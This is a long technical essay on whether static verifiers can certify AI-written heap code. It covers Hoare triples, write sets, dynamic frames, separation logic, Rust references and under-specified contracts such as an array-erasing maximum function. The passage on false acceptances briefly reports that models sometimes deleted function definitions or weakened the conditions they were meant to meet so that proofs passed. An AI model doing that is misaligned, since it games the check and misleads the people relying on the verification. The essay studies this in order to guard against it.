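# Can static verification certify heap-manipulating code written by AI?

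## What does a verifier prove about a program?

Static verification means proving, without running a program, that it meets a written specification on every possible input. The tool that attempts the proof is a static verifier. The specification, or contract, is a formal statement of what a function requires, what it guarantees and what it may change. The proof covers even inputs nobody thought to try, whereas a test shows how the program behaves on only one input.

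Program verification goes back to Alan Turing, around 1950, but it has remained specialist work because it takes so much labour. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort of verifying Amazon Web Services' authorization engine at four expert person-years. Language models make verification more pressing because they produce more code than people read carefully. They can also write a good part of the proofs.

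A verifier checks a program against its written specification. The proof covers the programmer's intention only to the extent that somebody wrote it into the specification, so it establishes less than the word "correct" suggests.

### Triples

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation on which these tools still rest. Its modern form is

{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of program, P is the precondition (what must hold when C starts) and Q is the postcondition (what must hold when C ends). The whole is a claim: if P is true before C runs, Q is true afterwards. For example, {x + 1 > 0} x := x + 1 {x > 0} is a true triple. Finding the left-hand side takes no insight. One takes the postcondition and puts the assigned expression, here x + 1, wherever the variable x occurs.

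Nobody knows in advance how often a loop will run, so Hoare's rule for loops requires an invariant, an assertion that remains true after every pass. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0, and as long as y ≤ r the loop subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the loop stops, r is also smaller than y, so r and q are the remainder and the quotient. Hoare's formal proof takes twelve lines and assumes only that the inputs are non-negative integers.

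That includes y = 0, for which the loop subtracts zero forever. The proof is still correct because the triple covers only runs that finish. In Hoare's words, it holds "provided that the program successfully terminates". This property is called partial correctness, and a program that loops forever on every input satisfies it for any postcondition. Total correctness also requires that the program terminate, and *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1975) extended Hoare's method to cover it.

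### From a contract to a solver

Take a function that computes an absolute value, adapted from the introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in:

```
absolute(x) returns y
  ensures  y >= 0
  ensures  y == x  or  y == -x
body:
  if x < 0 then y := -x else y := x
```

The two "ensures" lines are the postcondition. There is no precondition, since the function should work for every integer. The verifier goes backwards through the body and computes the weakest precondition, the least that must be true at the start for the postcondition to hold at the end. Here that gives one condition for each branch:

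- if x < 0, then −x ≥ 0, and −x equals x or −x;
- if x ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, and x equals x or −x.

A verifier proves a set of proof obligations, logical formulas that must all be true for it to accept the program. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form of an obligation as P ⇒ W, a formula with no program text left in it, where P is the function's stated precondition and W is the computed weakest precondition.

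The verifier now passes the formulas to an SMT solver. The letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories": the solver combines true-or-false logic with built-in knowledge of arithmetic, arrays and the like. It works by refutation. It looks for a value of x that would make an obligation false, say a negative x whose negation is also negative. If it can show that no such value exists, the obligation holds for every x. de Moura and Bjørner, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe these solvers as the core engine of many tools for program analysis, testing and verification. (The integers here are the unbounded ones of mathematics. In C, negating the most negative machine integer overflows, so a C version needs a precondition that excludes it.)

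Sometimes the verifier finds a bad value. Another function in the Dafny guide returns x + y and x − y, and its contract requires the sum to be greater than x and the difference to be less than x. Dafny correctly rejects the function because y might be zero or negative. Adding the precondition 0 < y makes the proof succeed, but each caller must then prove that the y it passes is positive.

### A caller sees only the contract

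Suppose the contract for absolute contained only its first line, y ≥ 0. Another function calls absolute(3) and asserts that the result is 3. Dafny rejects the assertion, even though the body of absolute returns 3 for this input.

Verification is modular. When Dafny checks a caller, it uses the contract of the called function and ignores the body. This keeps the checking fast and lets people analyse each function in isolation. *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C* (Frade, 2022) explains that Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, follows the same rule. Hoare had already seen that the proved assertions about a subroutine serve as a lemma in the proof of every program that calls it, and that a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same assertions.

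A body that sets y to 0 for every input also satisfies y ≥ 0, so Dafny accepts it. The proof is sound, even though the function is useless as an absolute value. To exclude this body, the programmer has to strengthen the contract until only the intended behaviour satisfies it. The implementer, whether a person or a language model, can decide anything the contract leaves open.

### The heap and aliasing

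So far an assignment to x has changed x and nothing else. Most real programs also work on the heap, meaning memory that a program reaches through pointers or references and that outlives a single function call. There, two names can refer to the same memory. This is aliasing, and it breaks the simple substitution rule. In C, *p stands for the value stored at the address that p holds:

```
*p = 1;
*q = 2;
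assert *p == 1;
```

If p and q hold different addresses, the assertion *p == 1 is true. If they hold the same address, the write through q replaces the 1 with 2, so the assertion is false. Substitution works backwards from the assertion. The last assignment is to *q, and the text "*q" does not occur in "*p == 1", so nothing changes. The assignment before it replaces *p with 1, leaving 1 == 1, which is always true. The rule has therefore "proved" an assertion that is false when p and q hold the same address. Hoare himself listed pointers among the language features that present real difficulty.

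Verifiers handle this with a memory model, which translates memory into mathematics. A common one treats the heap as a large array M indexed by addresses. The statement *q = 2 produces a new array that equals the old one except at position q. Position p still holds 1 only if p and q differ, so the solver has to consider both cases. In the example, it immediately finds that the assertion fails when p = q, and the programmer must either add a precondition that p and q differ or drop the assertion.

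Aliasing is not always harmful. Baudin and colleagues describe a C function that swaps the values behind two pointers, `a` and `b`. It saves `*a` in a temporary variable, copies `*b` into `*a`, and writes the saved value to `*b`. The last statement gives `*b` the old value of `*a`, so that half of the swap is immediate. Proving that `*a` ends with the old value of `*b` takes two cases. If the addresses differ, the last write did not touch `*a`, and if they are the same, the two values were equal from the start. In the run shown in the manual, a built-in simplifier proves the first obligation and the automatic prover Alt-Ergo proves the second.

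The verifier generates two obligations from this short contract and warns that nothing yet rules out invalid pointers. A fuller contract requires both pointers to be valid and adds a frame condition, the part of a specification that restricts what a function may change. Here it limits writes to *a and *b. With runtime error checks on, the verifier generates eight obligations for a function with three working statements: two for the postconditions, four for the memory accesses and two for the frame condition.

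### The tools

Five verifiers appear repeatedly in research on model-written code. They differ in the language they check and in how much of the proof they automate.

- Dafny is a language of its own. It relies on the SMT solver Z3, and it also proves termination, except in loops that the programmer exempts.
- Frama-C checks C programs against contracts in ACSL, the ANSI/ISO C Specification Language. Its WP plug-in generates the obligations, and it establishes termination only where the programmer supplies a measure that shrinks on each pass of a loop.
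- VeriFast, from KU Leuven, checks C, Java and Rust code with separation logic, in which an assertion also claims ownership of the memory it describes.
- Verus checks programs in a subset of Rust, again with an SMT solver.
- The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) supports proofs about C inside Rocq, a proof assistant in which the user builds a proof step by step and the machine checks each step. Its triples express partial correctness.

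### Who writes the specification?

"AI-written verified code" can mean three different divisions of labour, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the experiment used.

A person may write the specification and leave the code to a model. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code from formal specifications and prove it correct. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, 2024) describes a system in which one model writes a C function to a person's specification and another helps prove the function correct in VST.

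A model can also annotate code that already exists. Much of that work is writing auxiliary annotations (loop invariants, lemmas and hints), which the verifier needs for the proof but which aren't part of the intended behaviour. Fan and colleagues studied this for C functions and VeriFast. Sometimes the model must also write the contract, and it may then describe what the code does, bugs included, instead of what it should do.

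In the remaining arrangement the model writes both specification and code from a description in English, and no person has written anything formal.

Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, ran all three on programs from HumanEval, a set of small programming problems. The figures are the shares of programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on in at least one of five runs, with up to five rounds of repair per run.

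| The model receives | The model writes | Dafny (132 programs) | Verus (55 programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and code | Auxiliary annotations | 86% | 45% |
| Code | Contract and annotations | 79% | 31% |
| Contract | Code and annotations | 86% | 36% |
| Contract and description | Code and annotations | 82% | 40% |
| Description and the contract's helper functions | Everything | 61% | 24% |
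| Description | Everything | 29% | 15% |

The rates in the table are out of date. On a task of pure Dafny verification, Bursuc and colleagues found that models had improved from 68% to 96% within about a year. The drop towards the bottom of the table is more instructive, because part of it comes from a stricter test. Where the model wrote the contract, Shefer and colleagues required both that the verifier accept the program and that the model's contract imply a handwritten reference contract. Someone who asks a model for both specification and code has no such reference to compare with.

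### Failed proofs and false acceptances

Verification can disappoint in two opposite ways, and they call for different remedies.

A verifier may fail to prove a correct program because the solver runs out of time or an auxiliary annotation is missing. Fan and colleagues show a C function that adds a node to the end of a linked list. It has 16 lines of program code, and its proof in VeriFast takes 34 lines of auxiliary annotations. If a necessary annotation is missing, the proof fails even though the code is unchanged. This failure can look just like a real bug, and according to the Dafny guide, telling the two apart can be difficult. A failed proof takes time to deal with, but it doesn't cause a faulty program to be accepted.

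The other is a false acceptance, in which the verifier proves that a program meets its specification even though the program does something unintended. The absolute-value function that always returns 0 is an example. (Faults in the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes, including the verifier and the compiler, can also let a wrong program through.) When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost content in translation, and in others the human author had never captured the full description. They also had a model screen the translations for postconditions that had been reduced to "ensures true", which every program meets.

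Automated retries reduce failed proofs but not false acceptances. When a proof fails in Bursuc's and Shefer's set-ups, the verifier's error messages go back to the model, which tries again. A false acceptance produces no error message, so only a separate check can catch it. Shefer and colleagues added one because models sometimes erased function definitions or simplified the conditions they were supposed to meet. Their comparison with a reference works for small functions whose only effect is to return a value. But a function that writes to the heap can return the right value and still damage memory that its postcondition never mentions.

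## How does a specification say what must stay unchanged?

A bank account has a balance, a bank and a branch, and a method `deposit` adds a sum to the balance. The obvious postcondition is

```
balance == old(balance) + sum
```

where `old` refers to the value at the moment of the call. Nothing in this line mentions the branch, so a body that adds the sum and also moves the account to another branch satisfies it. The line is too weak for correct code as well. After a deposit, a caller cannot prove from this contract that the account is still at its old branch, even if the body never touches that field.

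*AutoFrame* (Rivera and Meyer, 2018) uses this example to explain why programmers don't just add `branch == old(branch)` and `bank == old(bank)`. Most methods change only one or two fields, so writing a line for each of the others is tedious. Whenever programmers add a field, they have to update every method's contract. If the new field is in a subclass, they also have to extend the parent class's contracts, even for methods that the subclass doesn't redefine.

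### The frame problem

This difficulty is called the frame problem, a name that comes from artificial intelligence. McCarthy and Hayes, in a 1969 passage quoted by Rivera and Meyer, discuss a formal proof that one person can get into conversation with another. They had to add the hypothesis that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. With n actions and m properties, they might have needed mn such conditions. A class with 20 methods and 30 fields could need up to 600. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter took up the problem for software in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995).

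On the heap, nobody can write the complete list at all. The author of `deposit` doesn't know which other objects will exist in the programs that call it, and has no names for them. So the contract has to work by exception: it names what may change, and everything else stays as it was. If W is the write set (the locations that the function may modify), H the heap before the call and H′ the heap after it, the frame condition is

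for every location ℓ that exists both before and after the call: if ℓ is not in W, then H′(ℓ) = H(ℓ).

A verifier must prove this formula when it checks the function's body, and it assumes the formula when it checks a caller. A larger W therefore makes the body easier to verify but gives callers less to rely on. If nobody has written the callers yet, only the first effect is visible.

### Write sets

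The most direct notation is a clause that lists W. Dafny's keyword is `modifies`, ACSL's is `assigns`, and JML, the Java Modeling Language, has `assignable`. Rivera and Meyer trace such clauses back at least to the specification language Larch in 1993. Frama-C's *ACSL 1.24*, the manual of the C notation, gives this contract for a function `incrstar(p)` that adds 1 to the integer behind a pointer:

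```
requires \valid(p);
assigns  *p;
ensures  *p == \old(*p) + 1;
```

Suppose a caller also has a valid pointer q, where `*q` is 7, and calls `incrstar(p)`. If p and q are provably different, q's location is outside the write set and `*q` is still 7. If they are provably equal, the postcondition implies that `*q` is 8. If we can prove neither, we can conclude only that `*q` is 7 or 8. The write set limits the aliasing question from the previous section to one location, but doesn't remove it.

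How precisely a programmer can specify W depends on the notation. In Dafny, listing an object in the `modifies` clause allows a method to write to all of the object's fields. *Specifications*, a chapter of the Dafny reference manual, shows a class with six fields and a method that increments one of them. With `modifies this`, the programmer has to add to the postcondition that each of the other five is unchanged. Naming only the incremented field in the clause makes those five statements unnecessary. Dafny has no equivalent for array elements, so a method that changes one element needs a postcondition that the rest are unchanged. In ACSL, a programmer can name a range of elements directly, as in `assigns t[0..n-1]`.

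A `modifies` clause can also permit fewer changes than it appears to. In a Dafny class for linked nodes, `modifies next` permits changes to the fields of the next node, but not to the link that leads there, because that link is a field of the current node, which the clause doesn't include.

A function's write set can depend on its input. The ACSL manual gives an example of a function that stores `n` in `*p` if `n` is positive and in `*q` otherwise. A single clause for both cases would have to list both `*p` and `*q`, so after a call with `n` equal to 5, the verifier could no longer use earlier facts about `*q`. ACSL lets the programmer split the contract into named behaviours, each with its own condition and write set, so the verifier can keep those facts (again provided that the pointers differ).

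### What a missing clause means

Verifiers treat the absence of the clause in opposite ways.

| Notation | Meaning of a missing write-set clause |
|---|---|
| Dafny | The write set is empty |
| CBMC contracts for C | The write set is empty |
| ACSL, function with a body | Unspecified; the tool computes an over-approximation of what the code modifies |
| ACSL, declaration without a body | The function may modify everything |

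The rule for CBMC, a model checker for C, comes from *Assigns Clauses* in Diffblue's documentation. OpenJML's *JML Reference Manual* defines a default for every kind of clause and also lets a Java programmer write `\nothing` or `\everything` explicitly. Dafny's `modifies` clause has no wildcard for "everything".

Dafny's verifier rejects a method that has no `modifies` clause if its body writes to an existing object. In ACSL, if a function with a body has no `assigns` clause, its writes aren't compared with any stated set, and the proof of its postcondition still succeeds. A language model's omission of the clause can therefore go unnoticed in Frama-C, which makes Dafny's default safer for generated contracts. A model can still make Dafny's error disappear by adding a clause that is too broad.

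Code with an empty write set can still write to memory it allocates. Dafny always adds the objects that a method allocates to its write set, and ACSL's frame condition covers only locations that exist both before and after the call. These writes don't invalidate anything proved in the caller before the call, because those facts can't be about objects that didn't exist yet.

Specification languages also differ on whether a function may temporarily change a location outside W, and their keywords can obscure which rule applies. Under "writes" semantics, a function may not assign to such a location, even if it restores the old value before it returns. Under "modifies" semantics it may, provided it restores the value, because only the values before and after the call count. Dafny and CBMC use writes semantics. ACSL uses modifies semantics, although its keyword is `assigns`. For JML, the rule depends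 on the tool. According to the ACSL manual, OpenJML applies writes semantics, while KeY, another verifier for Java, applies modifies semantics. With the same contract, a method that sets a flag outside W and then resets it can therefore fail in OpenJML and pass in KeY.

### Loops and predicates

The frame problem also arises at every loop inside a function. A verifier can rely only on what the loop's invariant states, so in principle the invariant would have to list everything the loop leaves unchanged. For local variables, verifiers solve this by checking which ones the loop body assigns and treating the rest as unchanged. Dafny treats the whole heap as one variable for this purpose, so writing a single array element counts as assigning the whole heap. A write set then protects the other locations. A Dafny loop may modify whatever its enclosing method may modify, unless the programmer gives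 the loop a narrower `modifies` clause. In ACSL, a `loop assigns` clause acts as an invariant that, at each iteration, every location that existed before the loop and is outside the set has the value it had before the loop.

Specifications also contain predicates, such as "array a is sorted", whose truth depends on many locations at once. To prove that a is still sorted after a method writes to array b, the verifier needs a description of the memory the predicate depends on. In Dafny, a `reads` clause provides it. If the predicate's read set and the method's write set don't overlap, the predicate keeps its value. Dafny's defaults for reading differ from those for writing. A method without a `reads` clause may read anything, while a function without one may read nothing on the heap.

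### Frames inferred from the code

A tool can compute the write set from the code instead of requiring the programmer to specify it. AutoFrame, which Rivera and Meyer built for the language Eiffel, collects every path that each instruction may change. For example, after the assignment `f := a`, `f` and `a` refer to the same object, so a second assignment `f.b := x` also changes `a.b`. An analysis that ignored aliases would collect only `f` and `f.b`. AutoFrame keeps a graph of possible aliases and looks up every other name for the object being changed, so it collects `f`, `f.b`, `a` and `a.b`. For a conditional, it takes the union of both branches, so the result may include locations that a particular run doesn't change.

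AutoFrame took about 25 seconds to reconstruct exactly all 169 handwritten frame clauses that had been used to prove an 8,000-line data structure library correct. It took less than four minutes on a 150,000-line graphics library.

Inferring the frame from the code saves a lot of writing when the code is right. It cannot detect an unwanted write, because the inferred frame includes whatever the code changes. If `deposit` wrongly changes the branch, the branch is added to the write set and the proof succeeds. Rivera and Meyer discuss this objection under the name "Assertion Inference Paradox". The objection is decisive for AI-written code, so somebody has to state the intended write set independently of the code, or at least read the inferred one and object to any unintended writes.

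### Write sets that depend on the data

A fixed list of names is enough for an account. It isn't enough for a linked list, whose nodes have no names in the program and whose number varies from call to call. The ACSL manual shows a function `incr_list(p)` that adds 1 to the value in every node of a list. Its write set is a formula:

```
assigns { q->hd | struct list *q ; reachable(p,q) };
```

Here `hd` is the value stored in a node, and `reachable(p,q)` holds if following the `next` links from p leads to q. The write set contains the `hd` field of each reachable node. It does not contain the `next` fields, so the function cannot rearrange the list.

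Kassios developed the general idea, dynamic frames, in his doctoral thesis. As Parkinson and Summers (2012) summarise it in *The Relationship Between Separation Logic and Implicit Dynamic Frames*, a method uses functions of the heap to declare which part of the heap it may modify. The frame is dynamic because the value of such a function changes when the heap does. For example, a list class might define `nodes(l)` as the set of all nodes in list l, and the write set of `insert(l, v)` would then be `nodes(l)`.

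A write set alone doesn't guarantee that two data structures stay separate when one of them grows. Suppose a caller has two lists, a and b, with no node in common, and inserts a value into a. The write set guarantees that b's nodes are unchanged, but `nodes(a)` is now larger, and the next call on a may modify all of it. If the contract of `insert` doesn't specify where the new node came from, the caller cannot rule out that it was one of b's, and so can no longer prove that the lists are separate. The usual remedy is a postcondition that every node added to the set is newly allocated and therefore cannot be part of b.

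Dynamic frames can describe almost any footprint, meaning the memory that a function may read or write. But many contracts must then state that sets are disjoint, and the solver has to reason about all of these statements.

### Separation logic

Separation logic moves statements about what must stay unchanged into the meaning of the assertions. Jipsen and Litak (2017), in *An Algebraic Glimpse at Bunched Implications and Separation Logic*, recount that Reynolds found the logic's earliest motivation in Burstall's 1972 work. Reynolds then developed a language of Hoare triples for programs in which several pointers can lead to the same updatable field. O'Hearn and others connected this language with a logic of resources.

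The basic assertion is `p ↦ 1`, read "p points to 1". It describes a piece of heap that consists of a single cell, at address p, with the value 1 in it. It also claims ownership of that cell, in that a program which starts with this assertion as its precondition may read and write the cell. (For languages with garbage collection, logicians use a variant in which the assertion stays true when the heap contains further cells.)

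The separating conjunction, written `*`, joins such assertions. A heap satisfies `P * Q` if it can be split into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q. So `p ↦ 1 * q ↦ 2` describes a heap with exactly two cells. It also implies that p and q are different addresses, because one cell cannot be in both parts.

The frame rule uses this operator to carry unaffected facts past a command:

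```
      {P} C {Q}
---------------------      provided C assigns no variable free in R
  {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If a statement R about a separate part of the heap is true before C runs, it is still true afterward. However large R is, it does not appear in the proof of C.

The previous section had a short program that defeats Hoare's substitution rule: `*p = 1; *q = 2`, followed by the assertion that `*p` is still 1. Start it on a heap of two cells that both contain 0. The rule for a heap write needs only the cell in question. For the first command it gives

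```
{p ↦ 0}  *p = 1  {p ↦ 1}
```

Taking `q ↦ 0` as R, the frame rule extends this to the whole heap:

```
{p ↦ 0 * q ↦ 0}  *p = 1  {p ↦ 1 * q ↦ 0}
```

The second command changes only q's cell, so this time R is `p ↦ 1`:

```
{p ↦ 1 * q ↦ 0}  *q = 2  {p ↦ 1 * q ↦ 2}
```

The final assertion contains `p ↦ 1`, as claimed. The proof needs no separate case for p = q, because the precondition `p ↦ 0 * q ↦ 0` is false when the two addresses are equal. A caller with equal pointers therefore can't establish the precondition.

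The rule needs the condition on variables because R can mention program variables as well as heap cells. Let R be `q ↦ n` and let C be the assignment `n = 7`. C doesn't touch the heap, so without the condition the rule would imply that if `q ↦ n` holds before the assignment, it also holds after. But if n was 0, the cell still contains 0, while `q ↦ n` now means that it contains 7.

The frame rule is sound because a triple in separation logic promises more than a triple in Hoare's logic. C must run without accessing any existing cell that P doesn't describe. The command `*q = 2` has no proof from the precondition `p ↦ 0` alone, unless q is known to equal p. This is why a contract in VeriFast needs no separate write set. As Murali, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FO-Complete Program Verification for Heap Logics*, describe the principle, each formula has an implicit piece of heap attached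 to it, and a function's contract takes that piece as the set of locations it has permission to modify. The contract

```
{p ↦ n}  incrstar(p)  {p ↦ n + 1}
```

does the work of all three lines in the ACSL version.

Recursive definitions extend this to data structures. For example, `list(x)` can mean that either x is null and its part of the heap is empty, or x points to a node whose `next` field leads to another list in a separate part of the heap. Then `list(a) * list(b)` states that the two lists share no node. If the contract for inserting into a ensures `list(a)` afterward, the frame rule preserves `list(b)`, and the specification no longer needs bookkeeping for new nodes.

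### What separation costs in automation

SMT solvers don't handle the separating conjunction directly. Its definition says that two sets of cells exist, so proving that one separation-logic formula implies another involves both "for all sets" and "there are sets". Murali, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that this alone makes the logic incomplete, meaning that no procedure can prove every valid formula, however long it runs. This happens because a formula can be true of several different pieces of heap. For instance, "P or Q" can hold on one piece that satisfies P and on another that satisfies Q.

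The remedy in the 2026 work builds on an earlier logic. *A First-Order Logic with Frames* (Murali, Peña and colleagues, 2019) adds to first-order logic an operator Sp, which gives the support of a formula, the one set of locations on which its truth depends. Two lists are disjoint if Sp(list(a)) ∩ Sp(list(b)) is empty. The frame rule becomes a theorem about models, which states that a change outside Sp(φ) cannot affect the truth of φ. Because each formula has one fixed support, the 2026 work obtains a proof procedure that succeeds on every formula valid under a slightly weaker reading of recursive definitions. This limits one cause of failed proofs for correct code but has no effect on false acceptances.

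### Permissions

Under plain ownership, a function that only prints a balance needs the balance's cell in its precondition, and owning the cell also lets the function write to it. Fractional permissions divide the ownership by attaching a number π, with 0 < π ≤ 1, to each points-to assertion. The full permission 1 allows reading and writing, and any smaller fraction allows only reading. Fractions of the same cell can be combined, to a total of at most 1, and must all specify the same stored value.

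Suppose a caller owns an account with a balance of 100 and passes half of its permission to a printing function. The function cannot write to the account because writing requires full permission, and it has no way to obtain the other half. The caller keeps that half, along with the fact that the balance is 100, and the frame rule preserves both across the call. When the function returns its half, the two halves must agree on the balance, so it is still 100. The postcondition therefore doesn't need an equation saying that the balance is unchanged.

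Implicit dynamic frames bring the same idea to tools built on SMT solvers. The programmer writes ordinary expressions such as `balance`, together with assertions of the form `acc(x.f)`, which stand for permission to access field f of object x:

```
method deposit(sum)
  requires acc(balance)
  ensures  acc(balance) && balance == old(balance) + sum
```

The method may access a location only if it has permission for it. The verifier can therefore infer the frame from the precondition, which is why the frames are called "implicit". Chalice, the verifier that Parkinson and Summers study, handles a call in two steps. It first "exhales" the precondition, checking its logical claims and taking the listed permissions away from the caller. Then it "inhales" the postcondition, returning permissions and assuming the new facts. During the call above, the caller gives up its permission for the balance,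 so the verifier discards what it had established about the balance's value. The caller keeps its permission for the branch, so the verifier keeps the facts about the branch.

Written this way, the connective `&&` behaves like the separating conjunction. Two half permissions for a location make a full one, and two full permissions for the same location are a contradiction. Separation logic describes pieces of heap, while Chalice uses the whole heap plus a mask that records which locations are safe to access. Parkinson and Summers defined one semantics that covers both, and proved that for the connectives tools usually support, a contract in separation logic translates into one for Chalice with equivalent proof obligations. A contract that is too permissive therefore remains so after translation, and the choice between the two notations is mostly a matter of convenience and tool support.

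### Mutable references in Rust

Rust builds a form of permission into its type system. A shared reference, `&T`, allows reading, and there can be many of them at once. A mutable reference, `&mut T`, allows writing, and while it is in use no other reference may reach the same data. The compiler enforces this before any verifier runs. (Special types such as `Cell` allow writes through shared references, and code marked `unsafe` can use raw pointers, which the rule doesn't cover.)

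Rust's ownership rules solve most of the frame problem between objects for Verus. If a function receives only `&mut a`, it cannot change `b`, so no contract needs to say that `b` stays unchanged.

Inside a, the programmer gets no such help. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, ran into this when they verified doubly linked lists with the help of a language model. When a function receives a mutable reference to a structure, Verus treats the call as a black box that may have changed any field, and the caller keeps only what the function's postcondition guarantees. Each field that should survive needs its own line:

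```
fn deposit(acc: &mut Account, sum: u64)
  requires old(acc).balance + sum <= u64::MAX
  ensures  final(acc).balance == old(acc).balance + sum,
           final(acc).branch  == old(acc).branch,
           final(acc).bank    == old(acc).bank
```

`old(acc)` is the account at the start of the call, and `final(acc)` is the account at the end. The last two lines are the equations that Rivera and Meyer wanted to spare programmers from writing. Rust has removed the frame problem between separate pieces of data, but within one piece, programmers must still specify what stays unchanged.

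The size of that piece depends on how the programmer stores the data. Many Rust programs keep the nodes of a list in one large array and link them by index, because Rust's ownership rules make linked references awkward. A mutable reference to the array then covers every node of every list in it. Antoneac and colleagues had to relate each node update in their index-based list to the list's abstract contents by hand.

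### Inside the footprint

Verus makes visible a rule that holds for every method here. The frame guarantees that locations outside the footprint keep their old values. Inside the write set, the postcondition is the only constraint, so the function may leave any value the type allows in a location the postcondition doesn't mention. The table shows how each notation can let `deposit` write to the entire account, and what the programmer can do about the branch.

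| Notation | Contract that exposes the branch | Ways to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `modifies this` | List only the balance field, or state that the branch is unchanged |
| ACSL | `assigns *a` | Write `assigns a->balance`, or add an equation to the postcondition |
| Separation logic | Full ownership of both fields in the precondition | Leave the branch out, or repeat its old value in the postcondition |
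| Implicit dynamic frames | `acc` for both fields | Ask for no permission to the branch, or only for a fraction |
| Verus | `&mut Account` | Pass a reference to the balance alone, or add an equation |

In each notation, a specification protects a field from change with either a narrower frame or a stronger postcondition. The narrower frame is usually better because it also covers fields added to the class later, while an equation in the postcondition protects only the field it names.

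A frame must still include every location that the function has to write. The contract of `incr_list` in the ACSL manual includes only those locations, since it allows writes to the value in each node and nothing else. It has no postcondition, however, and in ACSL a missing postcondition defaults to "true". A body that sets every value in the list to 0 therefore satisfies the contract, just as one that adds 1 does. The example is there only to illustrate the write set, and according to OpenJML's manual such under-specification is legitimate, with the right degree of precision depending on the purpose. To certify the function, someone would have to add a postcondition saying that the value in each node ends up exactly one higher than before, which no write set, permission or reference type can express.

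## How can code with an unwanted side effect pass verification?

The gap in `incr_list` is easy to spot because its contract has no postcondition. But a contract with a sensible precondition and an exact description of the result can look complete and still allow the function to destroy its input.

### A maximum function that erases its array

Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, gives a contract for a function that returns the largest of the n integers starting at address p. Partly in words, it reads:

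```
requires  n is positive, and p[0] to p[n-1] are valid
ensures   for every index i:  \result >= p[i]
ensures   for some index e:   \result == p[e]
```

The result must be at least as large as every element and equal to one of them, which is what "largest" means. Prevosto points out that a function could nevertheless set every element to 0 and return 0:

```
int max_seq(int *p, int n) {
  for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) p[i] = 0;
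  return 0;
}
```

For the array [3, 5], the caller should get 5. It gets 0, and the array is now [0, 0].

The proof needs one loop invariant, that the first i elements are 0. When the loop ends, i equals n, so every element is 0. The postcondition then reduces to 0 ≥ 0 for each index and 0 = 0 for at least one index, which exists because n > 0. The numbers 3 and 5 don't appear in these formulas because `p[i]` in a postcondition means the element at the time the function returns.

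An obvious correction is to compare the result with the original elements, using `\old(p[i])` and `\old(p[e])`. Returning 0 for [3, 5] now fails. But a body that finds the maximum, sets the array to zeros and then returns 5 still passes. This bug is harder to notice because the code also passes any test that checks only the return value.

REMS's *Arrays and loops*, a tutorial chapter for the C verifier CN, specifies a maximum function with a contract that lets the function change the array. The contract is written in the style of separation logic. Its precondition takes ownership of the array and names its contents A. Its postcondition returns ownership, names the new contents A_post, and requires the result to be at least as large as every element of A, but nothing relates A_post to A. The tutorial tests a deliberately broken implementation against this contract and finds two bugs, a read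 past the end of the array and a wrong starting value. A function that erased the array after finding the maximum would pass the same tests. The missing condition, `A == A_post`, appears in an earlier example in the chapter about reading a single element.

### The same function in four verifiers

The Dafny, VeriFast and Verus versions below adapt Prevosto's example. Their outcomes follow from each language's rules, not from published runs. The table shows the outcomes for the body that writes zeros and returns 0, assuming that someone supplies the loop invariants.

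| Verifier | No frame stated | Loose frame | Tight frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frama-C | Accepted | `assigns p[0..n-1]`: accepted | `assigns \nothing`: rejected |
| Dafny | Rejected, because the write set is empty | `modifies a`: accepted | No `modifies` clause: rejected |
| VeriFast | Rejected, but so is a correct body, which may not even read the array | Full ownership, new contents unconstrained: accepted | Same contents before and after, or only part of the ownership: rejected |
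| Verus | Not possible, since the parameter's type sets the permission | `&mut Vec<i64>`: accepted | `&Vec<i64>`: rejected by the compiler |

In ACSL, the loose clause protects all memory outside the array but not the elements, which it allows the function to change. Frama-C's language manual uses the same clause for `reset_array`, a function meant to set each cell to 0. Prevosto offers two repairs. One adds a postcondition that each `p[i]` equals `\old(p[i])`, which fails for [3, 5] because the 3 becomes 0. The other, shorter repair is `assigns \nothing`, which also protects global variables.

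A Dafny method can change existing objects only if the programmer adds a `modifies` clause, and programmers sometimes add one where it isn't needed. Course notes from the University of Porto define a counter whose method `GetValue` only reads the counter but has the clause `modifies this`. Its postcondition is `x == Value`, where `x` is the result. A body that set the counter to 0 and returned 0 would also satisfy this contract. Deleting the `modifies` clause would exclude that body. A programmer who wants to keep the clause could instead add a postcondition that the counter's value equals its old value.

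A loose VeriFast contract looks like this:

```
requires ints(p, n, ?before) &*& n > 0;
ensures  ints(p, n, ?after)  &*& is_max(result, after) == true;
```

Here `ints(p, n, vs)` asserts ownership of n integers starting at p, with the list vs as their contents. The question mark names a value, `&*&` is VeriFast's separating conjunction, and `is_max` is a function the programmer has written to define the two conditions on the maximum. The erasing body returns the array with `after` equal to [0, 0], whose maximum is indeed 0. Replacing both `?after` and `after` with `before` rules out this body, because the function must then return an array that still contains [3, 5]. Alternatively, the precondition can require half of the ownership, which is enough for reading but not for writing.

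The Verus contract makes the choice between old and new contents explicit:

```
fn max(v: &mut Vec<i64>) -> (m: i64)
  requires old(v)@.len() > 0,
  ensures  forall|i: int| 0 <= i < final(v)@.len() ==> m >= final(v)@[i],
           exists|i: int| 0 <= i < final(v)@.len() && m == final(v)@[i]
```

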